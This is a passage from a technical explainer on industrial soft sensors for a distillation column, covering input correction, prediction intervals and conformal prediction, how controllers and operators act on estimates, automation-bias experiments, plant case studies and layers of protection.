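Reconstruction fails if the other readings share the fault. Two temperature readings that pass through the same faulty signal converter agree with each other, which makes a correct third reading look wrong. A calculated tag doesn't provide an independent check either, because it repeats the errors of the meters it is calculated from. Some measurements, such as the flow from the only meter on a feed line, may have no closely related measurements from which to reconstruct them.

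### Choosing the references with a language model

A correlation between two readings cannot show whether they are independent or come from the same instrument. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (Zong, Jia and He, July 2026) therefore uses a language model to assess which measurements can be used to check others. Before training, the language model receives the variable names, units, sampling periods and any process descriptions. For each measurement, it describes the source, the role in the process, any formula behind it and any other measurements that could independently support it. A second model turns each description into 128 numbers. The language model is not used after this stage and is never given the live readings.

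A small numerical model uses these descriptions to select up to six readings of other measurements, from the current time step and the two before it, and combines them into a reference value *x*\*. It then moves the original reading *x* part of the way towards the reference:

$$x_{\text{corrected}}=(1-\eta a)\,x+\eta a\,x^{*}, \qquad a=\frac{q-0.95}{0.05}\ \text{ limited to the range 0 to 1}$$

The reliability *η* is close to 1 if the reference normally matches the reading well. The value *q* is the share of clean calibration data with a smaller disagreement than the present one, and the method adjusts a reading only if *q* is above 0.95. With *q* = 0.98 and *η* = 0.8, the reading moves 48% of the way to its reference. A real change in operation moves many readings away from their references at once. To avoid removing such a change, the method subtracts the median disagreement of the other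 measurements before calculating *q*.

The researchers tested eight types of neural network on three processes: heating a steel ladle, thickening mine tailings, and a simulated penicillin fermentation. The table gives the average reduction in mean absolute error, first on unaltered test data and then after they added faults such as offsets, drift, spikes and missing values.

| Process | Unaltered data | With added faults |
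|---|---|---|
| Steel ladle | 39% | 90% |
| Thickener | 9% | 86% |
| Penicillin (simulation) | 44% | 65% |
| Average | 30.7% | 80.3% |

The larger average measures how well the method repairs faults that the researchers designed and added to inputs they knew were sound. In the thickener's unaltered test, which included hidden changes in the process, R-squared stayed near 0.2 with or without the correction. Correcting the inputs could not make up for a change in how they related to the quality variable.

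The language model also accounts for only part of the gain. On the fermentation with added faults, the full method reduced the error of two networks by 78% and 72%. When the researchers chose the references by correlation instead, the reductions were still 57% and 44%. The main comparison is between each network with and without the correction, so it does not show how much better the method is than reconstruction with principal components.

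According to Zong and colleagues, the method is limited mainly by the plant's documents. If a description is incomplete or out of date, the method may use the wrong reference. The network also has to be trained on corrected inputs, so a plant cannot add the method to an approved soft sensor without retraining the sensor.

### Intervals from Gaussian processes and ensembles

Unlike input checks, which give a yes or a no, a prediction interval gives a range that should contain the true value with a stated frequency, such as 90%. Operators can use it to judge whether an estimate of 1.9% butane is safely below the 2.0% limit.

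A Gaussian process, one of the methods that Kano saw spreading in industry, calculates the interval from the similarity between the present readings and each training row. The variance of its estimate is

$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}^{\mathsf T}(K+\sigma_{\text{lab}}^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

The function *k* gives the modelled covariance between the butane contents at two sets of readings, which is high when the readings are similar. The vector **k** holds the values of *k* between the present readings and each training row, the matrix *K* holds the values among the training rows, and *I* is the identity matrix. The first term is the uncertainty without any training data, and the second is the amount by which the training data reduce it.

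In an example with one training row, the standard deviation is 0.30 points without data and the laboratory error is 0.05 points. The 90% interval for a new laboratory result is then ±0.12 points if the present readings match the row exactly, and ±0.50 points if they have nothing in common with it. The interval therefore widens automatically in unfamiliar conditions, provided that the engineers chose a suitable similarity function, but not when the process changes while the readings stay normal.

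An ensemble can do something similar for neural networks. Engineers train several networks from different random starting weights or on different samples of the rows, and combine their disagreement with the ordinary error:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\hat{y}_m-\bar{y})^2+\sigma_{\text{res}}^2$$

*M* is the number of networks, *ȳ* is their average estimate, and *σ*ᵣₑₛ is the typical error on held-out data. Five networks that estimate 1.80, 1.82, 1.79, 1.85 and 1.81% have a spread of 0.02 points. If they estimate 2.0, 2.4, 1.9, 2.6 and 2.2%, the spread is 0.26 points. But networks of the same design can all give similar wrong estimates. If their sigmoids saturate and all the estimates level off at about 2.4%, the spread stays small while the actual butane rises to 3%.

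With both methods, the stated 90% depends on assumptions that may be false, so engineers have to count how often laboratory results fall inside the interval, which is called its coverage. Research papers do not always report this. *Slack More, Predict Better* promotes its type of model for its ability to represent uncertainty, but compares nine models on three plants using four measures of accuracy and none of coverage.

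### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval, and works with any model. Engineers set aside *n* laboratory results that the model has not learned from, calculate the size of the error on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a miss rate *α*, *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026) gives the rule

$$q=s_{(k)}, \quad k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil, \qquad \text{interval}=[\hat{y}-q,\ \hat{y}+q]$$

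where *s*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th smallest error and the brackets mean rounding up. For the column, one month gives 90 results. A 90% interval needs *k* = 0.9 × 91, rounded up to 82. If the 82nd smallest error is 0.16 points, an estimate of 1.90% has an interval from 1.74 to 2.06%, and the operator cannot be sure that the product is within the limit.

The rule needs at least (1 − *α*)/*α* calibration results (*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, 2025). A 90% interval therefore needs 9 results, and a 99% interval needs 99, which take 33 days to collect. With fewer results, the interval is infinitely wide.

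The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets. According to *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), the coverage from one set follows a Beta distribution. With 90 calibration results, the standard deviation of the coverage is 3 percentage points, so a nominal 90% interval may well cover 87% or 93% of new results. The guarantee is also an average over operating conditions, so an interval can cover 92% of results in steady operation and 70% after feed changes and still reach 90% overall.

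All this assumes that the calibration results and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes exchangeability as a formal version of a stable process under control. Drift breaks the assumption because errors after a change differ from those before it. Suppose the butane errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. If fouling then shifts every estimate by 0.08 points, the 90% interval covers only about 80% of new results.

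### How long it takes to notice

The number of laboratory results needed to detect a fall in coverage from 90 to 80% is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}+0.842\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}}{0.9-0.8}\right)^2\approx 69$$

This assumes a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. At three results a day, collecting 69 results takes 23 days.

Counting hits and misses is slow because it ignores the size and direction of each error. Averaging the signed errors would detect the same 0.08-point shift, with the same risks, after about 10 results, or just over three days. Plants can use both methods, because estimates that only become more scattered produce more misses but leave the average error at zero.

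Intervals are hard to adjust without new reference values, as studies of outdoor air sensors show. In *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, Choi (2026) adapted intervals for pollutant concentrations to new conditions using only readings from cheap sensors and weather data. This improved coverage under artificial shifts, but coverage still fell well short when the data moved from spring to autumn or from one year to the next. In *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026), intervals had close to the intended coverage when calibrated against true values, but when calibrated against the sensors' own readings they were too wide in some cases and missed too many true values in others.

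### Adaptive intervals and late results

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes the miss rate used in the rule after every result. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, extend it to results that arrive late:

$$\alpha_{t+\tau}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

The target *α* is 0.1 for a 90% interval, err is 1 if the result fell outside its interval and 0 if it fell inside, and *τ* is the delay, counted in results. With a step size *γ* of 0.05, one miss lowers the miss rate used to set the next interval from 0.10 to 0.055, so the interval widens from the 90% level to the 94.5% level. Nine results inside their intervals then return the rate to 0.10.

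Over a long period of *T* results, the average miss rate must approach the target, whatever the process does. If every starting value is 0.1, the difference is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{T}\left(\frac{0.9}{\gamma}+1\right)$$

The column's laboratory reports each result before the next sample is taken, so *τ* is 1. After a year, or 1,095 results, the coverage is within 1.7 percentage points of 90%. If the analysis took 20 hours, two more samples would be taken before the result arrived, *τ* would be 3, and the bound would widen to 5.2 points. Both bounds apply to the average over the year, which could still be good even if coverage were poor for a fortnight after a feed change.

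El Halabi and Brandt measured these gaps on simulated errors. After a sudden shift of two standard deviations, coverage stayed below 89% for 101 results when *τ* was 1 and for 158 when it was 5, or 34 and 53 days at three results a day. These figures overstate the recovery time because they averaged coverage over the latest 100 results. Longer delays generally made coverage fall further, but didn't always make the loss last longer. Keeping only the latest 100 errors instead of 250 shortened the recovery in 24 of 28 comparisons. When nothing had changed, a large step size only made the intervals worse.

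### Coverage and detection at a Merck plant

Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, tested conformal intervals on five years of data from a Merck plant, covering about 1,200 batches of a chemical used in chip-making. They used a random forest because, in their experience, neural networks tended to overfit so little data. The model estimated each batch's quality before production began, from environmental conditions and tests of the raw materials.

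The forest's estimates alone identified only 1.9% of the batches that fell outside the plant's control limits. Flagging every batch whose 90% interval crossed a limit caught about 80%. That figure is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, which the study does not report, because flagging every batch would have caught 100%. With frequent retraining, the intervals were about half as wide as the range between the control limits. If they were symmetric around the estimates, the rule would flag every batch whose estimate lay outside the middle half of that range, which could include many good batches.

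Overall coverage was above 90%, but it fell below 90% for batches near the upper control limit, where the forest's errors were also larger, so a 90% interval caught only 80% of the bad batches. Gao and colleagues think the most likely cause is an unmeasured factor that affects the quality of those batches. An interval calibrated on all batches is therefore least reliable near the limit, where it is needed to decide whether a batch is bad.

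During this period a supplier moved production to another site, and without retraining, coverage fell below the target. It rose back towards 90% when the researchers retrained the model after every five batches, or roughly every ten days. They suggest tracking coverage over the most recent batches to check how well the model is working.

### What to do on a warning

A warning is useful only if the plant has decided beforehand what happens next. The response depends on which failure is likely:

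| Warning | Estimate in the meantime | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| An input drops out for a few minutes | Hold the last good estimate | No extra sample |
| An input stays faulty | Reconstruct it, or switch to a simpler model without it | One sample to check the replacement |
| T-squared shows an unfamiliar condition | Keep the estimate but widen the interval | Sample at once |
| A laboratory result falls far outside the interval | Widen the interval | Repeat the sample |

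Holding the last value is safe only for a short time. If the tray cools by 1.5 °C an hour, the butane content rises by 0.15 percentage points an hour, so it passes the 2.0% limit after 80 minutes while the held estimate still shows 1.8%. Holding the value for no more than 15 minutes would keep the error below 0.04 percentage points. The display also has to mark the value as held, because otherwise the flat line looks like a steady column.

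A simpler model can take over for days if it does not use the faulty input. Engineers should build it in advance and test it on data recorded after its training data. They should also keep updating its bias from laboratory results while it is on standby, because otherwise the estimate may jump when the program switches models.

No formula gives the right interval width for an unfamiliar condition, because the calibration errors come from familiar conditions. Errors from earlier upsets are a better guide. In the earlier example, the RMSE after feed changes was 0.30 points, which gives a 90% interval of about ±0.5 points, compared with ±0.13 points in steady operation. An estimate of 1.8 ± 0.5% is too uncertain to show whether the product is good, so the plant needs a sample.

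An extra sample taken at the time of the warning gives a result in 2 hours instead of up to 10, but the column still makes 160 tonnes before the result arrives. Every false alarm requires an analysis, so in practice the number of extra samples the laboratory can handle determines how low the alarm limits can be set.

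## What happens when controllers and operators act on the estimate

An error in a soft sensor's estimate affects the product only when a controller uses the estimate or an operator adjusts the column because of it. A controller acts on every value it receives, while an operator can choose to wait, ask for a sample or ignore the estimate.

### A steady estimate and an off-specification product

Most industrial controllers have integral action, which means that they keep adjusting for as long as the reading differs from the setpoint. In the hypothetical column, the reading is the estimate *ŷ*, and the controller sets the heating *u*:

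$$u(t)=u_0+K\left[e(t)+\frac{1}{T_i}\int_0^t e\,dt'\right], \qquad e=\hat{y}-y_{\text{target}}$$

Here *u*₀ is the initial heating, and the constants *K* and *T*ᵢ set how strongly and how quickly the controller reacts. The integral keeps changing until the gap *e* is zero, so the heating can settle only when the estimate equals the target. If the estimate is the true butane content *y* plus an error *δ*, the product settles at

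$$y=y_{\text{target}}-\delta$$

If the target is 1.8% and the sensor reads 0.3 points low, the screen shows 1.8% while the product contains 2.1%, which is above the 2.0% limit.

Suppose the tray thermometer starts to read 3 °C too high at 09:00. The linear formula's estimate drops to 1.5%, so the controller reduces the heating. If the controller closes half of the remaining gap every 20 minutes, the column behaves like this:

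| Time | Estimate on the screen | True tray temperature | Butane in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 1.50% | 95.0 °C | 1.80% |
| 09:20 | 1.65% | 93.5 °C | 1.95% |
| 09:40 | 1.73% | 92.8 °C | 2.03% |
| 10:00 | 1.76% | 92.4 °C | 2.06% |
| 11:00 | 1.80% | 92.0 °C | 2.10% |

On the screen, this looks like a short disturbance that the controller handled well. The column also uses less steam, so the fault could appear as an efficiency gain in a monthly report. If the estimate had only been displayed to the operator, it would have stayed at 1.5%, and the product at 1.8%, until somebody reduced the heating.

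An error in the other direction would leave the product at 1.5% butane. That meets the specification, so no customer would complain, but every day the column would use more heat than necessary.

A new feed that raises the butane content to 2.1% without changing the tray temperature gives the same result. The estimate on the screen stays at 1.8%, so the controller makes no correction.

The bias update eventually removes the error, but the column makes off-specification product in the meantime. With *k* = 0.3, the product falls from 2.10 to 2.01% after the first laboratory result and to 1.95% after the second, which arrives 10 to 18 hours after the fault. By then the column has made roughly 760 to 1,400 tonnes of product above the limit.

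### Training data from a controlled column

Control also changes the records that engineers will use to check the sensor and build the next one. Suppose the butane content had a standard deviation of 0.30 points before the controller used the estimate, and the sensor's RMSE was 0.15, which gives an R-squared of 0.75. A controller that holds the estimate at exactly 1.8% removes all the variation that the sensor can detect and leaves only the sensor's errors. This halves the standard deviation of the butane content to 0.15 points. But because the estimate is now constant, R-squared falls to about 0, even though the RMSE is still 0.15. An engineer who looked only at R-squared might scrap a sensor that was still working well.

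Retraining on these records is riskier. If the estimate depends on a single tray temperature, a controller that holds the estimate at 1.8% also holds the tray at 95 °C. The records then contain almost no information about how the temperature affects butane content, and a penalty on large weights pushes the temperature's weight towards zero. If the retrained sensor gives it a weight of −0.01 points per degree instead of the correct −0.1, the controller has to heat the tray by 5 °C instead of 0.5 °C to lower the estimate by 0.05 points, and the true butane content falls by 0.5 points. Testing the sensor on records from the controlled period would not reveal the fault, because the tray temperature barely varied then.

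A related problem arises when operators act on forecasts, because their actions change the results used to retrain the model. If a model forecasts 2.2% butane in an hour, the operator adds heat and the next sample may contain 1.8%. The training table then pairs conditions that were leading to 2.2% with a result of 1.8%. After enough of these rows, a retrained model stops giving the warning that operators relied on to keep the product good.

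Engineers can limit these effects by recording when the controller was using the estimate and keeping rows from before that time. They can also move the target at random times, for example between 1.7 and 1.8%. Like the deliberate reflux tests, this makes the temperature vary for reasons unrelated to the feed, but it uses some extra steam.

### A good prediction can be bad advice

As the reflux example showed, a model can predict accurately and still be wrong about what happens when somebody changes an input. The Brazilian iron-ore plant is another case. Besides the neural network, *Soft Sensor* describes a decision tree fitted to find out when the silica stayed between 2.9 and 3.9%. One of the tree's rules was that the flow of amine, a chemical that helps to remove silica, should be at most 8.4 cubic metres an hour. Of the records that satisfied this rule and conditions on the iron content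 and the feed flow, 78% met the specification.

More amine normally lowers the silica, so the rule seems to point the wrong way. The engineers' explanation is the same as for the reflux: operators add amine when they see high silica. Some invented figures show the consequence:

| Ore | Amine the operators use | Silica in the records | Silica if the amine were 8 m³/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8 m³/h | 3.4% | 3.4% |
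| Poor | 10 m³/h | 3.9% | 4.5% |

A model that knows only the amine flow correctly predicts 3.4% silica at 8 cubic metres an hour. If someone therefore cuts the flow from 10 to 8 while the plant is processing poor ore, the silica rises to 4.5%. If both ores are equally common, the two averages are

$$E[y\mid a=8]=3.4\%, \qquad E[y\mid \text{do}(a=8)]=\frac{3.4+4.5}{2}=3.95\%$$

The left-hand average covers the times when operators chose a flow of 8 cubic metres an hour. The "do" on the right means that somebody sets the flow to 8 regardless of the ore. A soft sensor that only displays the present silica content needs the left-hand relation, but a controller or a program that recommends an amine flow needs the right-hand one. Scores on past records cannot confirm that the model has learned the right-hand relation.

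### When a correction pays

An operator who sees an estimate of 1.8% has to decide whether to add heat now or wait for the laboratory. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, give the general rule that their control-room adviser follows, which is to choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a)=\sum_j U(a,h_j)\,P(h_j\mid\varepsilon)$$

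The *h*ⱼ are the possible states, *ε* is the evidence, and *U* is the value of each outcome. For the column there are two states, within the limit and over it. If the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ* and average zero, the chance *p* that the product is over the limit is

$$p=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.0-\hat{y}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a correction costs one unit, whether or not the product needed it, and a missed breach costs eight. Waiting then costs 8*p* on average, so a correction pays when *p* is above 1/8, or 12.5%. If the plant counts only the cost of needless corrections, the threshold is 1/9, or 11.1%, which leads to the same decisions here.

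| Standard deviation of the error | Chance that the product is over 2.0% | Average cost of waiting | Cost of correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points | 9% | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.30 points | 25% | 2.02 | 1 |

If the error is 0.15 points, the operator should wait. If a flawed test gave 0.15 but the real error is 0.30, waiting costs twice as much as correcting, so an operator who relies on the test will wrongly wait.

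A sound test can mislead the operator in the same way if it reports only one overall error figure. In the earlier example, the overall RMSE of 0.125 points implies a 5% chance of a breach when the estimate is 1.8%. After a feed change, the RMSE was 0.30 points, which raises that chance to 25%.

Under this rule, a less accurate estimate makes the column use more heat. The operator should act when the estimate reaches 1.83% if its error is 0.15 points, but at about 1.65% if the error is 0.30 points. The lower threshold means the column has to run with a purer product, which takes more heat.

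### Following a wrong estimate

This calculation assumes that operators give the estimate the weight it deserves. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated recommendation and discount information that contradicts it. It often goes with complacency, which means failing to check the recommendation.

The most detailed experiments used a simulated process. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise a life-support system that controls the air in a space capsule. When something failed, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Three groups of 14 had an automated aid that diagnosed the faults, and a fourth worked without it.

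The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, and the groups that used it identified nearly all of them at the first attempt, compared with 91% in the group without it. The aid then gave one wrong diagnosis. Between 36 and 50% of the students in each aided group followed this diagnosis, although the researchers had warned them that the aid could fail and told them to check. In the group without the aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly.

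Telling people to check may not be enough. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to expose the mistake. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, while the students who caught the error slowed down. In a second experiment, five students opened all the necessary readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis, and four of them could not correctly recall what they had just seen. Similarly, a record that an operator opened the tray-temperature trend doesn't prove that the operator compared it with the butane estimate.

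Seeing the aid fail helped much more. The second experiment had 88 students, half of whom saw the aid fail at the start of the session. When it failed at the end, two of those 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. A plant could copy this by including wrong estimates in its simulator training.

The capsule's instruments provided enough information to settle each diagnosis, but the column's operator often cannot tell whether the butane estimate is right until the laboratory result arrives. Manzey and colleagues also found that students who used the aid skipped more of the necessary checks when checking was more complicated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar result from a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

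A task in pathology is closer to reading a soft sensor, because the answer is a percentage that people compare with a limit. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, with 25% as the threshold. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In 38 of the 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led an expert to reverse a correct judgement. In another 29, the expert corrected an earlier error. The AI improved performance overall. Time pressure made the harmful reversals larger but not more frequent.

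Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the pull that a displayed number has on a person's own estimate. A common measure is the weight of advice:

$$w=\frac{F-I}{A-I}$$

*I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final answer. Suppose an operator judges from the tray temperatures that the product contains 2.1% butane, while the soft sensor shows 1.8%. If the operator settles on 1.95%, the weight is 0.5. The operator now believes that the product is within the limit, despite not accepting the sensor's figure. In the pathology experiment, the AI's number influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on it less.

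In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), 48 volunteers, mostly students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI adviser and others without. The plant had 80 alarms, as well as nuisance alarms unrelated to the problem. When the pressure control failed, the adviser cut the average reaction time from 276 to 107 seconds. When the main nitrogen supply failed, it cut the average from 267 to 63 seconds. In a third scenario, with a cooling fault, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

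The group with the adviser gave worse answers to questions about the state of the plant during the scenarios. But in questionnaires afterwards, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally, so the advised group may not have noticed that it was less aware. The finding is not settled, because Abbas and colleagues, from the same research project, report that the adviser increased awareness among 47 participants. The scenarios did not test wrong advice in either case.

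Student experiments probably overstate the problem for experienced operators. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and the studies that found bias under similar conditions found much less of it. Many of the other studies paid online participants to judge matters in which they had no stake. The figures of 7% among pathologists and 36 to 50% among the students fit this pattern, although the tasks were too different to compare directly.

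### Ignoring a good estimate

Operators can also trust a sensor too little. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at Dow, says that operators must turn off anything they can't explain, because their job is to keep the plant safe and running. He is equally wary of operators who follow advice without investigating. A unit may be performing badly because an instrument is plugging or the feed has changed, and a new setpoint would not fix either problem.

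In the same article, human-factors engineer Dave Strobhar describes how much operators' understanding can matter. When a belt broke on one unit's air cooler, the operator knew that the automatic control would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, so he adjusted its model to hold the feed steady during the repair. The unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. On a similar unit, another operator could say only that the control system had cut the feed. Strobhar adds that operators get out of practice when most of their work is automated.

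Experiments confirm that people reject good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet they were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers. If the AI performed as stated, many participants must have overruled correct answers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The cadets followed wrong advice less often but were no more willing to accept correct advice. Training people to be sceptical may therefore protect against bad estimates without helping them use good ones.

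Trust also recovers slowly. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, one early failure sharply lowered the students' trust, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore it. The students kept checking thoroughly throughout, which was an advantage. If an operator needed 20 laboratory results that agreed with the butane estimate, recovery would take about a week, or almost three weeks with one sample a day.

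The threshold for action makes operators more likely to distrust the estimate. If a display raises an alarm whenever the chance of a breach is above 12.5%, most of its alarms may be false. When the chance is 25%, for example, three out of four alarms are false. The alarms are still worthwhile because a missed breach costs much more than a correction, but an operator who has just seen three alarms followed by good laboratory results may well ignore the fourth. Engineers should explain this to operators before the alarm goes into service. They can also reduce the number of alarms by requiring the chance to stay above the threshold for several minutes, which prevents an estimate that hovers around 1.83% from setting off the alarm repeatedly.

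Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, propose another way to limit the load. Their display always shows the main diagnosis and whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the matching procedure for abnormal operation. It shows alternative diagnoses, their confidence levels and the trends behind them only when operators ask for them. Cho and Lee have not yet tested this design with operators.

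### Explanations and displayed ranges

An explanation could help operators decide when to trust an estimate, provided they can check it. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), workers at a Siemens factory made 9,600 assessments of electronic products with the help of an AI quality score. One group saw only the score, while the other also saw a coloured map of where the defect might be. Workers with the map overruled 96.9% of the wrong scores, compared with 86.4% for workers without it. They also followed 98.6% of the correct scores, compared with 93.5%.

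The map worked less well for radiologists looking for lung lesions. It raised their overall accuracy, but they overruled only 50.8% of the wrong scores with the map, compared with 57.7% without it. The map probably helped factory workers more because they could compare the marked spot with a picture of a good product, whereas a shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge. A soft sensor's explanation is even harder to check. If the explanation is that a low tray temperature raised the estimate, the operator can confirm the temperature but not the butane content.

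Written explanations can persuade people whether or not the AI is right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants without AI experience who at first disagreed with the AI and were given a text explanation changed their answer in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate.

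A soft sensor's written explanation of its estimate may read well without matching how the estimate was produced. *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation* uses a language model to estimate the melt flow rate of polypropylene and describe the steps behind the estimate in plain words. Heiko Claussen of the software company AspenTech told Chemical Processing that a language model asked to explain a controller would make something up. AspenTech's own advisory software runs simulations and ranks the options, so engineers can trace each option back to a calculation.

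Displaying an estimate's uncertainty has had mixed results. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of staffing forecasts with nurses and shift planners. Participants often misread the 95% prediction intervals, and the intervals made them less confident in their decisions. The misreading is a more serious problem than the lower confidence, because an operator should be less sure of 1.8 ± 0.5% than of 1.8 ± 0.1%. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), by contrast, showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong.

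The format may explain part of the disagreement. Rollwagen and colleagues cite an experiment on skin-cancer screening in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when it expressed its uncertainty as a frequency. For the column, the display could show that about one in four products with this estimate is over the limit. The operator also needs that figure to make the decision, and would have to work it out from an interval.

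Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. In *Engaging with AI*, questions from the AI helped participants tell good suggestions from bad ones, though participants still tended to follow wrong ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recommends requiring users to consider why a recommendation might be wrong. An operator could not do this for an estimate that changes every minute, but a plant could require it before a large setpoint change.

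### Estimates in plant use

Published accounts of operators acting on estimates describe the models in more detail than the results. At the Brazilian flotation plant, the soft sensor let operators act every five minutes instead of waiting at least two hours for the laboratory. On the last 12 days of data, the network had an R-squared of 0.50 and a mean absolute error of 0.80 percentage points, while the acceptable band, from 2.9 to 3.9%, is only one percentage point wide.

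If the errors follow a bell curve, a mean absolute error of 0.80 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.0. Even when the estimate is 3.4%, the middle of the band, the silica would then have a 62% chance of being outside the band. The true chance could be lower if a few large errors dominate the average. The engineers call the faster response the project's great achievement, but they report no silica figures from before and after the installation, and no comparison with repeating the last laboratory result. Operators may have been reacting faster to an estimate too inaccurate for the task.

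The Milazzo refinery in Sicily introduced its neural estimates more cautiously. *Neural Net-Based Inferential Quality Control on a Crude Unit*, by Bonavita, Martini and colleagues, describes six networks that went into service there in January 2000. The networks estimate the temperature at which 95% of each product has evaporated, and the laboratory checks that temperature once a day. The estimates were typically within 3 °C of the laboratory results, while two laboratories testing the same sample can differ by 3 to 4 °C.

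The refinery showed the estimates to operators first and planned to use them for automatic control only after they had proved reliable. When an instrument fails, the operators' console shows an alert, and the network keeps using the last good value. Operators can enter a different value only while the instrument's signal is invalid, so they can't override a working instrument by mistake. The early results cover the accuracy of the estimates, but not what operators did with them or whether the products improved.

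The most recent example is COMPAS, a system Evonik described in November 2026. The subsidiary Evonik Oxeno uses it at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. The engineers built a physical simulation of the process, checked it against plant data, ran more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast AI models on the results. The models recommend efficient settings on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision. Training on simulations avoids the amine problem because engineers chose the simulated settings, with no operator reacting to the product. The recommendations still depend on how well the simulation matches the plant.

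In the first applications, including the separation of 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons, steam use per tonne fell by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%. Evonik does not say how accurate the models' estimates are, how it measured the savings, or whether the system replaced any laboratory analyses. It attributes the high energy use of such plants partly to the safety margins that operators keep to protect product quality. Nothing suggests that quality suffered, but the column with the faulty thermometer also used less steam as its product got worse, so laboratory results are needed to show convincingly that a steam saving did not come from lower quality.

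### Accidents and lost product

None of these accounts describes an accident or a batch of bad product that the plant traced to its soft sensor, but this is weak evidence of safety. Suppliers and plant owners wrote most of the accounts, often soon after installation, and had little reason to publicise failures. A plant could also easily overlook a biased estimate as the cause of a problem. If the estimate led the controller to move the column off-specification, and the column made 1,000 tonnes of product with 2.1% butane, the plant might record the cause as a faulty thermometer or a difficult feed.

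The danger of acting on a plausible but false reading is much better documented for physical instruments than for soft sensors. In March 2005, operators restarting a distillation tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled it while the level transmitter showed the level falling. Flammable liquid escaped and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people. A soft sensor that takes a faulty reading as an input can pass the fault on to its estimate. This is one reason plants keep separate safety equipment that does not depend on the estimate.

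## Safeguards, standards and regulation

A plant has several layers of protection between a fault and an accident, and its separate safety equipment is one of them. A soft sensor normally belongs to the layers that respond first, the control system and the operator's alarms, and a plant may claim only a limited reduction in risk for these. How much evidence regulators and plant managers should demand before relying on a soft sensor's estimate depends on what the estimate is used for.

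### Layers of protection

Suppose the cooling at the top of the hypothetical column fails while the heater keeps boiling the liquid. The vapour no longer condenses, so the pressure rises. The basic control system responds first and reduces the heating. If that doesn't work, an alarm sounds and the operator closes the steam valve. At a higher pressure, a safety instrumented system with its own transmitter, logic and valve cuts off the steam automatically. If that fails too, a relief valve opens mechanically and releases the vapour to a flare.

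Engineers estimate how often all the layers will fail by multiplying the frequency of the first fault by each layer's chance of failure:

$$f=f_0\,p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4=0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.01\times0.01=10^{-7}\ \text{per year}$$

In this example the cooling fails once in ten years. The controller and the operator each fail on one demand in ten, and the safety system and the relief valve each fail on one in a hundred. Multiplying these figures gives a cooling failure that gets past all four layers once in ten million years, which is valid only if the layers fail independently.

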